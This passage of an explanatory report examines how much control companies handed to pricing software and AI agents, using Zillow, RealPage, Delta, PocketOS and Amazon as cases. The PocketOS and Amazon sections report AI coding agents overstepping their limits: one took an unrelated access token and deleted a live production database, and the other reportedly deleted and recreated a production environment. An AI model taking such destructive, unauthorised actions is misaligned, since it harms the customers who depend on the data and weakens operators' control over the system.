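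Parker also said that Zillow had decided to buy faster after a strong start to the year. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. According to Zillow's securities filing for the quarter, the value of its inventory rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later. Over the same period, Zillow increased its borrowing under credit facilities from $670 million to $2.67 billion. A shortage of renovation workers made matters worse because each week of delay extended the period the forecast had to cover.

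On October 18, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later it announced that it was closing the business. Chief executive Rich Barton gave the reason on a call: "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). Fortune describes one house that Zillow bought for $350,000, relisted almost immediately for $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000, a 6% loss before other costs.

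### Why a model that is right on average can lose money

Even in a stable market, an automated buyer can lose money because owners choose which offers to accept. An owner usually has more information about the house than the model does, and can compare the offer with what the neighbors got. The owner refuses an offer that is too low, so the company misses a possible profit, and accepts one that is too high, so the company loses money.

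Suppose a company makes offers on 300 houses that it could resell for $400,000 each, and its fee exactly covers its costs. Using a pricing model, it offers $20,000 too little for 100 houses, the right amount for 100 and $20,000 too much for 100, so the model's average error is zero. The acceptance rates below are invented, but they produce an overall rate of 10%.

| Offer | Offers made | Owners who accept | Result per house | Total |
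|---|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 100 | 2 | $20,000 gain | $40,000 gain |
| $400,000 | 100 | 8 | $0 | $0 |
| $420,000 | 100 | 20 | $20,000 loss | $400,000 loss |
| All offers | 300 | 30 | $12,000 average loss | $360,000 loss |

The company could respond by cutting every offer by $12,000. If one owner in the first group, four in the second and 13 in the third then accept, it buys 18 houses instead of 30 and still loses $24,000 in total. To break even, it has to cut its offers further and buy even fewer houses, which a company that wants to grow quickly will be reluctant to do.

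Zillow told investors that only about 10% of the sellers who seriously asked for an offer accepted it. This fits the example but doesn't prove that those sellers had received inflated offers. Zillow could have tested this by comparing the offers that owners refused with what other buyers later paid for the houses. If the refused offers were too low on average and the accepted ones too high, sellers' choices about which offers to accept were costing Zillow money.

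Zillow made money in the second quarter and lost it later. Owners could refuse low offers in both periods, so selection alone can't explain the change, but it probably made the later losses larger. Suppose a company offers $20,000 too little for every house in spring and $20,000 too much in autumn. More owners accept the higher offers, so it buys 2,000 houses in spring and 8,000 in autumn. It gains $40 million and then loses $160 million, although its average error over the two seasons is zero.

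### How much Zillow lost

When a company expects to sell its inventory for less than it paid, accounting rules require it to record the loss immediately as a write-down. On November 2, Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter and predicted another $240 million to $265 million for the fourth. In its next shareholder letter, Zillow (2022) reported a fourth-quarter write-down of $93 million, because houses had sold for more than it expected.

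| | Third quarter of 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 8,353 |
| Inventory write-down | $304 million | $93 million |
| Homes division's loss before tax | $422 million | $342 million |

The letter gives the two write-downs together as $405 million, slightly more than the $397 million in the table. By either figure, Zillow's November forecast was also wrong, this time too pessimistic. That supports Barton's point that these prices were hard to predict, but it also means Zillow closed the business when its losses looked worse than they turned out to be. Zillow lost an average of $24,738 per home, or about 6%, before interest on the homes it sold in the fourth quarter.

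The write-downs account for less than half of the division's $881 million loss for the year. The rest includes the costs of staff, marketing, interest and closing the division. The division lost about $118 million in the first half of the year, even though it was making money on each house in the second quarter. It needed to sell many more houses to cover its fixed costs, so management had a strong reason to grow.

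### Limits that could have contained the loss

A limit on the price of each house would not have helped much. If Zillow had required a senior manager's approval for any house above $500,000, a typical $400,000 purchase would have gone through without review. At that price, the 9,680 homes it bought in the third quarter cost about $3.9 billion. A manager who reviewed one of these purchases would have had little reason to object, since paying $24,000 too much for a house is an ordinary mistake.

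The danger for Zillow was making the same pricing mistake on many houses. Suppose a company buys 10,000 houses and misjudges the value of each by a typical $20,000 in either direction. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically off by $20,000 × √10,000, or $2 million. If a wrong forecast makes the company overpay by $20,000 for every house, it loses $200 million. Buying more houses reduced Zillow's independent errors relative to the amount it spent, but increased its total loss from a shared error.

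A cap on total inventory limits the second kind. Zillow's third-quarter write-down of $304 million was about 7.5% of its inventory's cost. With a $1 billion cap and the same rate of loss, the write-down would have been about $75 million.

Such a cap has to include houses that the company has agreed to buy but doesn't yet own. In early November, Zillow held about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by RISMedia (2021). A cap on owned homes alone would have missed nearly half of these commitments. Because of the contracts, Zillow had to keep buying after it stopped signing new ones. It sold 8,353 homes in the fourth quarter and still had about 10,000 when the quarter ended.

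The cap would also have kept the business small. In a shareholder letter quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow said that home buying would become consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would require too much capital. Under a low cap, Zillow Offers would probably have kept losing money, but the company could have treated the loss as the cost of a test. It could have raised the cap once its forecasts had stayed within two percentage points through both a fast and a slow market.

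A second possible control is a trigger that stops purchases when resale results are poor, but those results arrive late. If houses take three months to resell, a company buying at Zillow's third-quarter pace acquires about 9,700 more before it learns how the first ones did. The time until detection in the exposure formula is then months rather than hours, so the company still needs the cap to limit purchases in the meantime.

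A company can shorten the delay by watching how many of its listed houses need a price cut and how quickly buyers make offers. It can see even sooner what share of owners accept its own offers. If that share suddenly rises from 10% to 15%, owners may have noticed before the company that its offers are too generous. A human analyst should then check the prices before the company resumes buying.

The trigger should also react to unexpectedly good results. Zillow's second-quarter return was nearly three times the upper limit of its target range, so its forecasts were already badly wrong, but the error looked like a success because it was profitable. A rule that paused expansion whenever returns left the range in either direction would have made management examine the forecasts before the market turned.

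### Did the model or the growth target cause the failure?

Zillow says prices became too hard to predict, but investors who are suing the company blame management. Their law firm, Hagens Berman (2024), says Zillow had fallen behind its internal home-buying targets and started a risky initiative that it hid from shareholders. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* summarizes the investors' claim that Zillow overpaid for thousands of properties to catch up with competitors. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Comes Off The Ropes Swinging With Solid Q4 IMT Performance* also describes Zillow as buying heavily in late 2021 to match its rival Opendoor.

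Industry-wide results give Zillow's account some support. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes that iBuyers bought and resold fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. In several metropolitan areas, the typical house sold at a loss. If the slowdown had affected only Zillow, the industry median would probably have fallen less. But Zillow made about 36% of the industry's 27,244 purchases that quarter, so its own mistakes may have lowered the median. A better test would compare what Zillow and Opendoor paid for similar houses in the same city and month. If Zillow consistently paid more, the difficult market could not be the whole explanation.

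Zillow's decision to buy houses faster explains much of the size of the loss. If Zillow had kept its inventory at the $491 million it held at the end of 2020, a write-down of 7.5% would have cost it about $37 million. The wrong forecasts made each house unprofitable, and buying faster multiplied the total loss about eightfold. Parker's account of the decision comes from the company, so this part of the case against management doesn't depend on the lawsuit.

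It is less clear whether management also raised offers above the model's recommendations. If it did, some of what looks like forecasting error was a deliberate choice. Records of each model price and any later adjustment would show whether this happened, so a company that lets software set prices should keep such records.

### Who bore the loss

Owners who sold to Zillow at inflated prices gained. Shareholders bore most of the loss, and both classes of Zillow's traded shares were down more than 18% by midday on November 3, according to Berman Tabacco (2021), a law firm looking for investors to represent. Zillow also said it would cut about a quarter of its jobs. Michigan Public put the workforce at more than 6,400 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) at roughly 8,000, so the cut would affect about 1,600 to 2,000 people, most of whom presumably had no say in how fast the company bought houses.

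Other homebuyers may have lost too. Fortune argues that Zillow probably helped bid up prices in the range that first-time buyers often favor. Zillow disputes that it competed with first-time buyers. iBuyers' share of the market peaked at only 1.9% in the third quarter, so any effect on national prices was probably small.

Investors began suing in November 2021. A federal judge allowed them to proceed as a class in August 2024, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Investor Class Survives Appeal in Suit Over Home-Flipping* (2025) reported. On October 5, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Law360 gives the trial date as September 2027, almost six years after the closure.

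Even if the investors win, many shareholders will recover nothing. The class covers only people who owned or bought the stock during a three-month period in 2021, according to RISMedia's *Zillow, MRED and Compass Complete Two Days of Testimony* (2026). Present shareholders would also bear part of any payment the company itself makes. Zillow denies wrongdoing and reports in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the legal note to its 2025 accounts, that it has set aside no material sum for the case.

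The class action concerns what executives told investors, and a company can lose such a case even if its use of a pricing model was reasonable. KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* reports that Zillow's lawyers say the company disclosed the risks of a new business that did not work out. Other shareholders have sued executives and directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they failed to maintain effective internal controls. Those suits are closer to the question of who should have limited purchases based on the model's forecasts, but the courts still had them on hold at the end of 2025.

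## RealPage's rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The software is an automated system rather than an AI agent like those that set prices in Andon Labs' shops, and a landlord's staff can reject any rent it recommends. But the software made accepting a recommendation much easier than rejecting it, and a setting called auto-accept could apply a new rent without anyone looking at it. Many landlords may therefore have handed over much of their pricing without formally deciding to.

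Most of what is publicly known about this process comes from the Department of Justice's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The Department alleges that RealPage helped competing landlords keep rents high. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has tested the Department's account at trial. The settlement has changed some of the practices described below.

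### How the software arrived at a rent

RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, priced about 3 million apartments. Every night, landlords' systems sent RealPage the rents on signed leases after discounts, the length of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. RealPage also collected data through its other products, which covered more than 16 million apartments, and made over 50,000 calls a month to landlords.

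The software priced each floor plan, a group of similar apartments in one building. It forecast how many leases the building should have signed by a given date and recommended a new rent if the actual number differed. It calculated the size of the change by using competitors' leases to estimate how many renters the building would gain or lose at each price. It could also recommend an increase when competitors' rents had risen, even if the building was leasing as planned.

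The software also used competitors' leases to determine a market range for rent. It would not recommend a rent below the bottom of that range, which protected landlords against low rents, but it could recommend one above the top.

### What it took to reject a recommendation

Each morning, the property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept the recommendations for all floor plans at once. To reject them, she had to deal with each floor plan separately and give a written business reason, such as construction nearby, and not just a preference for another price.

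The manager's reasons went to a pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee. If the advisor disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's superior. Some landlords used their own staff as advisors, but RealPage trained and certified them. Landlords that bought the advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy.

Most delegation policies require an employee to get approval for an unusually large commitment. RealPage's process instead required a manager to justify leaving a single rent unchanged, while one approval could raise every rent in the building. RealPage also employed the person who reviewed objections to its recommendations, which is poor segregation of duties.

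### How auto-accept widened the software's authority

With auto-accept on, a recommendation took effect without review if it stayed within set limits. The default limits were a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week, or $60 and $160 on a rent of $2,000. Landlords could change these limits or turn the feature off.

The limits controlled how fast a rent could change, but not the total change. If the rent rose by the full 8% every week, $2,000 would become about $2,720 after four weeks without anyone approving an increase. The software would rarely recommend this, but a bad forecast could cause it. A landlord could prevent it with a cumulative cap, for instance by requiring approval once a rent has changed by 10% in three months.

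An option called partial auto-accept further weakened the limits. If the daily limit is 4% and the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent by 5%, to $2,100, an ordinary approval threshold would require a person to review the increase. Partial auto-accept instead raises the rent by 4%, to $2,080. If the software still recommends $2,100 the next day, the remaining $20 is within the limit and also goes through, so the full increase takes effect a day later without anyone reviewing it.

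In internal guidance, RealPage told staff to confirm during setup that auto-accept was on. Its training material described building enough trust for clients to accept very wide limits, and eventually all recommendations. If a landlord didn't want the feature, advisors were to suggest turning it on with a limit of 0%, which accepts no changes. The Department alleges that this was meant to ensure that later discussions would only be about how wide the limits should be. A landlord that went from 0% to 3% and then to 10% might never have explicitly decided whether software should set its rents.

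### Does a manager who rarely rejects a price still decide it?

RealPage replied that its software only suggests rents and that customers accept the suggestions less than 50% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. The Department of Justice says landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023, if acceptance means a final rent within 1% of the recommended one. But nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

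The acceptance rate can understate the software's influence. If a manager rejects an increase on Monday and accepts the same increase on Tuesday, her acceptance rate is 50%, but the rent still ends up at the level the software recommended.

The Department's wider ranges can overstate how often managers accept the software's recommendations. Suppose the rent is $2,000, the software recommends $2,030, and the manager keeps the old rent. She has rejected the recommendation, but her price is still within 2.5% of it. Because most daily changes are probably small, even a manager who ignored the software would often charge a rent close to its recommendation.

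A landlord could measure how much the software influences a manager's pricing by hiding its recommendations for a random tenth of floor plans until she has written down her own prices. If those prices differ from the software's by 4% on average, but her final prices for the other floor plans differ by only 1%, the software is influencing her decisions.

A manager may reject few recommendations because the software is good, so a low rejection rate alone doesn't show that she has lost control. How hard it is to reject a recommendation matters more. In a building with 12 floor plans, spending five minutes explaining each rejection would take an hour, and RealPage asked managers to finish by 9:30 a.m. She might then have to defend her prices to her boss. She also had limited means of checking the recommendations. RealPage said in its defense that landlords could not see competitors' prices, which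 means the manager could not inspect the individual leases behind a recommendation.

If the Department's description is accurate, many property managers had the right to reject a rent but little practical freedom to do so. The landlord chose the software, could change the auto-accept limits, and collected the rent, so it remained responsible for the price even if its manager had little say. A landlord that keeps the default limits is still delegating, and should record them in its delegation policy with the name of the person who approved them.

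### Shared data and responsibility for the rent

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. The Justice Department alleges that landlords agreed to share confidential data through RealPage and to use its software in a way that aligned their rents.

Neither allegation depends on how often managers accepted a recommendation. A landlord whose managers carefully reviewed every rent could still be liable for sharing data. A landlord could also use auto-accept for every apartment without sharing anything, if the software relied only on public listings and the landlord's own records. The Department says competitors' data could affect an apartment's price even after a manager overrode the recommendation, because the software also used that data to adjust prices for different lease lengths.

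Human review of the recommended rents is no defense to this kind of claim. The landlord can't blame the software, because the alleged offense is the landlord's own agreement to share data and align prices. RealPage can't rely entirely on the landlord's right to reject a rent, because RealPage allegedly organized the data sharing.

RealPage says the data were anonymous and aggregated. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Prosecutors cite a landlord that raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Rents may have been rising nearby anyway, so the example is weak evidence without a comparison to similar buildings that didn't use RealPage.

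The complaint also shows why a company should keep its software's limits confidential. In January 2018, a director at the landlord Greystar gave a competitor, Willow Bridge, Greystar's standard auto-accept settings, including the daily and weekly limits. These limits showed Willow Bridge how quickly Greystar's prices could change without human approval.

### The federal settlement

RealPage and the Department of Justice filed a settlement on November 24, 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. The Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, several of which directly address the practices described above.

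| Alleged practice | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Competitors' confidential data feed into each recommendation | The software may use only the owner's data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Models learn from competitors' recent leases | Training data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Auto-accept comes with default limits | Each landlord must set its own limits |
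| Rejecting a rent takes more work than accepting it | RealPage may not impede rejections, or require or reward acceptance |
| Recommendations can exceed the market range but not fall below it | Recommendations may go equally far in both directions, by a percentage the landlord sets |

A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the Department may inspect its code. The settlement lasts seven years but can end after four.

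Auto-accept remains legal, and the settlement sets no maximum, so a landlord can still allow changes of 8% or even 20% a week. Someone at the landlord must choose the number, which makes it easier to establish later who delegated the decision. But if a pricing advisor suggests 3% and 8%, many landlords will probably accept those figures without much thought. The parties may also disagree about whether asking for a written reason "impedes" a rejection.

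*Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the Justice Department defended the settlement as a full solution against criticism from a group that favors stronger enforcement. In September 2026, several states that have not settled with RealPage urged the court to reject the company's argument that the federal agreement had made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

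### Who paid

Landlords have paid most of the money so far. In a separate class action, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. On October 15, 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists dozens of landlords that settled, but not RealPage. All of the listed landlords deny wrongdoing. The approval dismisses the claims only against the defendants that settled, although Strupp describes the lawsuit as settled.

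| Who settled | With whom | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage | Department of Justice | None |
| Dozens of landlords | Renters in the class action | $359.9 million |
| Greystar | Several states | $7 million |
| Two landlords | District of Columbia | $9.3 million |

The Greystar figure comes from WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, and the District of Columbia figure comes from Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

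The class settlement covers seven years and comes to about $120 per apartment before lawyers' fees, if divided among 3 million apartments. If the software had raised a $1,500 rent by 1%, the tenant would have paid an extra $180 in one year. Renters who file a claim may receive more than $120, because others will not file.

Greystar, Cortland and LivCor also settled with the Department. On July 6, 2026, the Department filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments and is the fifth defendant to settle, counting RealPage. According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, Willow Bridge admitted no wrongdoing but would have to stop using any company's pricing software if it relies on competitors' confidential data. Each landlord that signs such an agreement therefore has to check how its supplier's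 software works.

Some states have also passed laws on shared pricing software. A New York law enacted in October 2025 forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that pools data from several owners and recommends prices. RealPage challenged the law in court in November. California's law, also enacted in October, covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's price. Under the second ban, the steps needed to reject a recommendation could matter a great deal to the software's supplier.

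### Delta's staged use of Fetcherr

Delta Air Lines has expanded its use of pricing software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company. The software was involved in pricing about 1% of Delta's domestic network in November 2024 and 3% in July 2025, and Delta aimed to reach 20% by the end of 2025, according to PhocusWire. Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, stressed that 20% was only a goal, according to AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices*. It is unclear whether Delta reached it.

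Delta calls the product a "pricing recommendation functionality", which suggests that people make the final decision. RealPage also described its rents as recommendations, but some took effect without review. Delta says it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. Even 3% of 10 million fares is 300,000, which would take one analyst 5,000 hours to review at a minute each. Delta's staff can therefore realistically control the system only by setting its limits and reviewing samples or overall results.

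Lawmakers have mainly objected to how the system might affect passengers. In a letter published by Senator Warner's office, senators warned that individualized pricing would threaten privacy and raise fares to each customer's "pain point". Delta replied that it does not use personal data to set individual fares. In a letter from Representative Chuy García's office (2025), House members then complained that Delta had not answered the senators' substantive questions. They also said that Delta planned eventually to use the system for all its pricing.

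As of August 2026, Delta still maintained that the system used only aggregated market data. In an opinionated blog post, *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, Leff (2026) accepts that this describes current practice but argues that Delta is avoiding the question of its plans. In 2024, Delta had told investors about an offer for "you, the individual". Chief executive Ed Bastian now calls the technology "augmented intelligence" and says it will make employees better at their jobs. Leff also notes that the Department of Transportation, not the Federal Trade Commission, polices unfair practices by airlines.

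Expanding software's control in stages limits the losses from a mistake. Suppose an airline sells $10 billion of tickets a year, and faulty software loses 5% of the revenue on the fares it controls. The airline loses $5 million a year if the software controls 1% of sales, $15 million at 3% and $100 million at 20%. The flights priced without the software also provide a comparison, which the published results of Walmart's pilot lacked.

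A small test can make the software look better than it is. Suppose it cuts fares on an 8 a.m. flight and fills the plane with passengers who would otherwise have taken the same airline's 10 a.m. flight. The 8 a.m. flight looks like a success and the 10 a.m. flight like a failure, but the airline has gained nothing. The airline can avoid this by testing the software on whole routes instead of single flights.

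Competitors may also ignore price changes on 3% of an airline's network but respond to changes on 20%. If they use the same supplier, the airline faces the same questions about shared data as RealPage's customers, and it can't answer them from its own sales figures. A test during a calm period also reveals little about how the software will price seats after a storm cancels hundreds of flights. Higher revenue can't reassure the senators, because Delta could achieve it by charging some passengers more. Delta would need to compare what different groups of passengers paid for similar seats.

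The share of sales also doesn't measure how much freedom the software has. Software that prices 20% of sales, but might need an analyst's approval for every large fare change, could have less freedom than software that prices 3% without limits. A mandate for pricing software therefore needs to limit the size of each price change as well as the share of sales. It should also specify what results would justify raising that share again and what results would reverse the last increase. The goal Delta announced in July 2025 gave only a percentage and a date.

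## The database deletion at PocketOS

Limits on spending and price changes don't stop an agent from deleting records. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of booking software for car rental firms. That database held the live data its customers depended on. The agent was supposed to be doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The deletion took about nine seconds and cost nothing, so a spending limit would not have prevented it.

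### What the agent did

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. According to Crane, the company used the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During its task, the agent found a login credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

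To do so, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one command through Railway's API, the interface other software uses to give Railway instructions. Railway's system deleted the volume, which contained the live data, without requiring confirmation.

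When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is plausible, but an agent's own explanation is weak evidence. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. The rule therefore did not clearly cover the deletion, though even a better-worded rule would have been a soft limit.

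### What customers lost and what Railway recovered

The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer subscribers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

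Crane wrote his account before the recovery, when Railway still could not tell him whether it was possible, so early reports described three months of data as lost. On Sunday, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes. The 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch. By then, the rental firms had been without their recent bookings for more than a day.

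The two companies also describe the backups differently. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway engineer Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Both accounts can be true, because PocketOS could not see or restore those copies without Railway's help.

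A company shouldn't plan on such a rescue. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer asked Railway to recover a deleted volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

### The missing controls

PocketOS's most basic problem was that the agent could use a token its task didn't require. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that its setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

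A token limited to one environment might not have helped, though. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the web addresses of its live service, the agent could presumably still have used it to delete the live database. The safest token would have allowed only changes to web addresses. PocketOS could also have run the agent on a machine that held no production tokens.

Another AI agent has also confused test and live systems. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of his course website while using Anthropic's Claude Code. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the software to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. In both cases, separate credentials for live systems would have protected the data despite the agent's mistake.

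A second missing control was confirmation before destructive actions. Asking the user to type "DELETE" gives little protection, because an agent can type it too. Crane therefore wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message. The message should include the database's name and whether it is live, because a busy engineer may otherwise approve the wrong deletion without noticing.

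PocketOS also needed a recent backup in a separate account that the agent could not reach. With a daily copy, the company would have lost at most a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing. Restoring that copy once a month as a test would have shown whether the backup worked.

The fourth control, delayed deletion, already existed in part of Railway's product. Customers who deleted a volume through its web dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but deletions through the API, the interface that software used, took effect at once. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

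### When an undo period can replace approval

Requiring approval before an agent acts takes people's time on every action, even when the agent is right, while a period for undoing actions takes little time unless something goes wrong. An undo period also gives people better information, because they can see what the action did instead of having to predict it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions a month, ten of them by mistake. Reviewing a deletion costs $40, and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes. An undo period costs $2 per deletion in extra storage. Staff notice nine of the ten mistakes before it ends, and each restoration costs $500.

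| | Approval beforehand | Undo period |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cost | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of restoring data | $0 | $4,500 |
| Mistakes that become permanent | 2 | 1 |

The undo period is cheaper and safer here, but only because staff notice most mistakes before it ends. They will notice a missing production database within minutes, but may not notice a deleted tax archive until someone needs it the following spring. The undo period for the archive should therefore last a year or more.

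The PocketOS agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Car rental firms open on Saturdays and would have noticed in time, but an office that closes for the weekend would have discovered the loss on Monday, too late to undo it. Messaging a named person as soon as a deletion starts would reduce this risk.

The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted data, and staff must know how to reverse a deletion. In July 2026, a Railway customer accidentally deleted a volume of development data and tried to recover it within the undo period. The customer attached the volume to a service but still could not read the data, according to the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026).

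For some acts, an undo period comes too late because the effect has already reached someone outside the company.

| Act | Can the company undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Yes, during the delay | Delayed deletion and a separate backup |
| Releasing faulty code | Usually, though customers may already have suffered | Gradual release and a quick return to the old version |
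| Canceling a car booking | Only until another customer takes the car | Approval for bookings that start soon |
| Sending a payment | Only with help from the bank or recipient | A hold before payment, and approval of new recipients |
| Disclosing customer data | No | Approval beforehand, or no access to the data |

A company can make some of these acts reversible for a while by delaying them. If it holds every payment to a new supplier for a day, it can cancel a mistaken one before the money leaves. This works less well for urgent payments, and a delay can't help once data has been disclosed, because deleting an email from the sender's account doesn't remove it from the recipient's.

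### The outages at Amazon

Amazon has more engineers and stricter procedures than PocketOS, but it has also had trouble with an agent's access to live systems. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was down for 13 hours in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

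Amazon confirmed the December interruption but blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It said the failure affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

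Amazon told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second disruption did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. It later said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. The two statements are compatible if the second event disrupted only internal work.

The two explanations of the December outage also differ less than the argument suggests. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and nobody had required the usual second approval. Poor access settings may have made the deletion possible while the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done similar damage, but that doesn't show a person would have chosen to delete the environment.

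### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems at AWS. Another engineer, not necessarily a more senior one, has to check the work.

The evidence for a stricter rule in Amazon's retail business is contradictory. In March 2026, after the shopping site had failed for nearly six hours, the Financial Times reported on a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to a copy of that report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers require senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon denied having such a requirement. In its own correction, Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

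NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day program of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 important retail systems. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true if the program applied to all changes, including those made without AI. Amazon disputes the reported rule requiring senior sign-off, but it announced the peer review at AWS itself.

Amazon and the press also disagree about AI's part in the retail outages. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Fortune (2026), a meeting document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Amazon says only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have applied to that incident, because the engineer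 acted on the advice himself. A senior colleague might have caught the problem if the rule had covered every risky change.

### What sign-off costs in delay

Suppose a company's engineers make 200 AI-assisted changes a week, and a senior engineer needs 20 minutes to check each one. The checks take about 67 hours a week, the working time of nearly two people. If the senior engineer's time costs $120 an hour, each check costs $40. If each change also waits four hours, and each hour of delay costs the company $10, the total rises to $80 per change.

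If one change in 1,000 would cause an outage and the reviewer catches half of those, sign-off saves money only when an outage would cost more than $160,000. An online checkout outage may cost that much, but an outage in an internal sales report probably wouldn't. It therefore makes more sense to limit extra checks to the most important systems than to require them for everything an AI tool has touched.

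Senior engineers already do much of the work of fixing AI output. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said these fixes took up most of the time AI had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. Sign-off would add to senior engineers' work.

Delay can also make an outage worse. If a broken checkout loses $5,000 a minute, waiting 20 minutes for approval costs $100,000. Engineers should be free to return to the last working version without approval, as long as someone reviews the decision afterward. Deleting and rebuilding the environment should still require a second person's approval.

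### Who was responsible?

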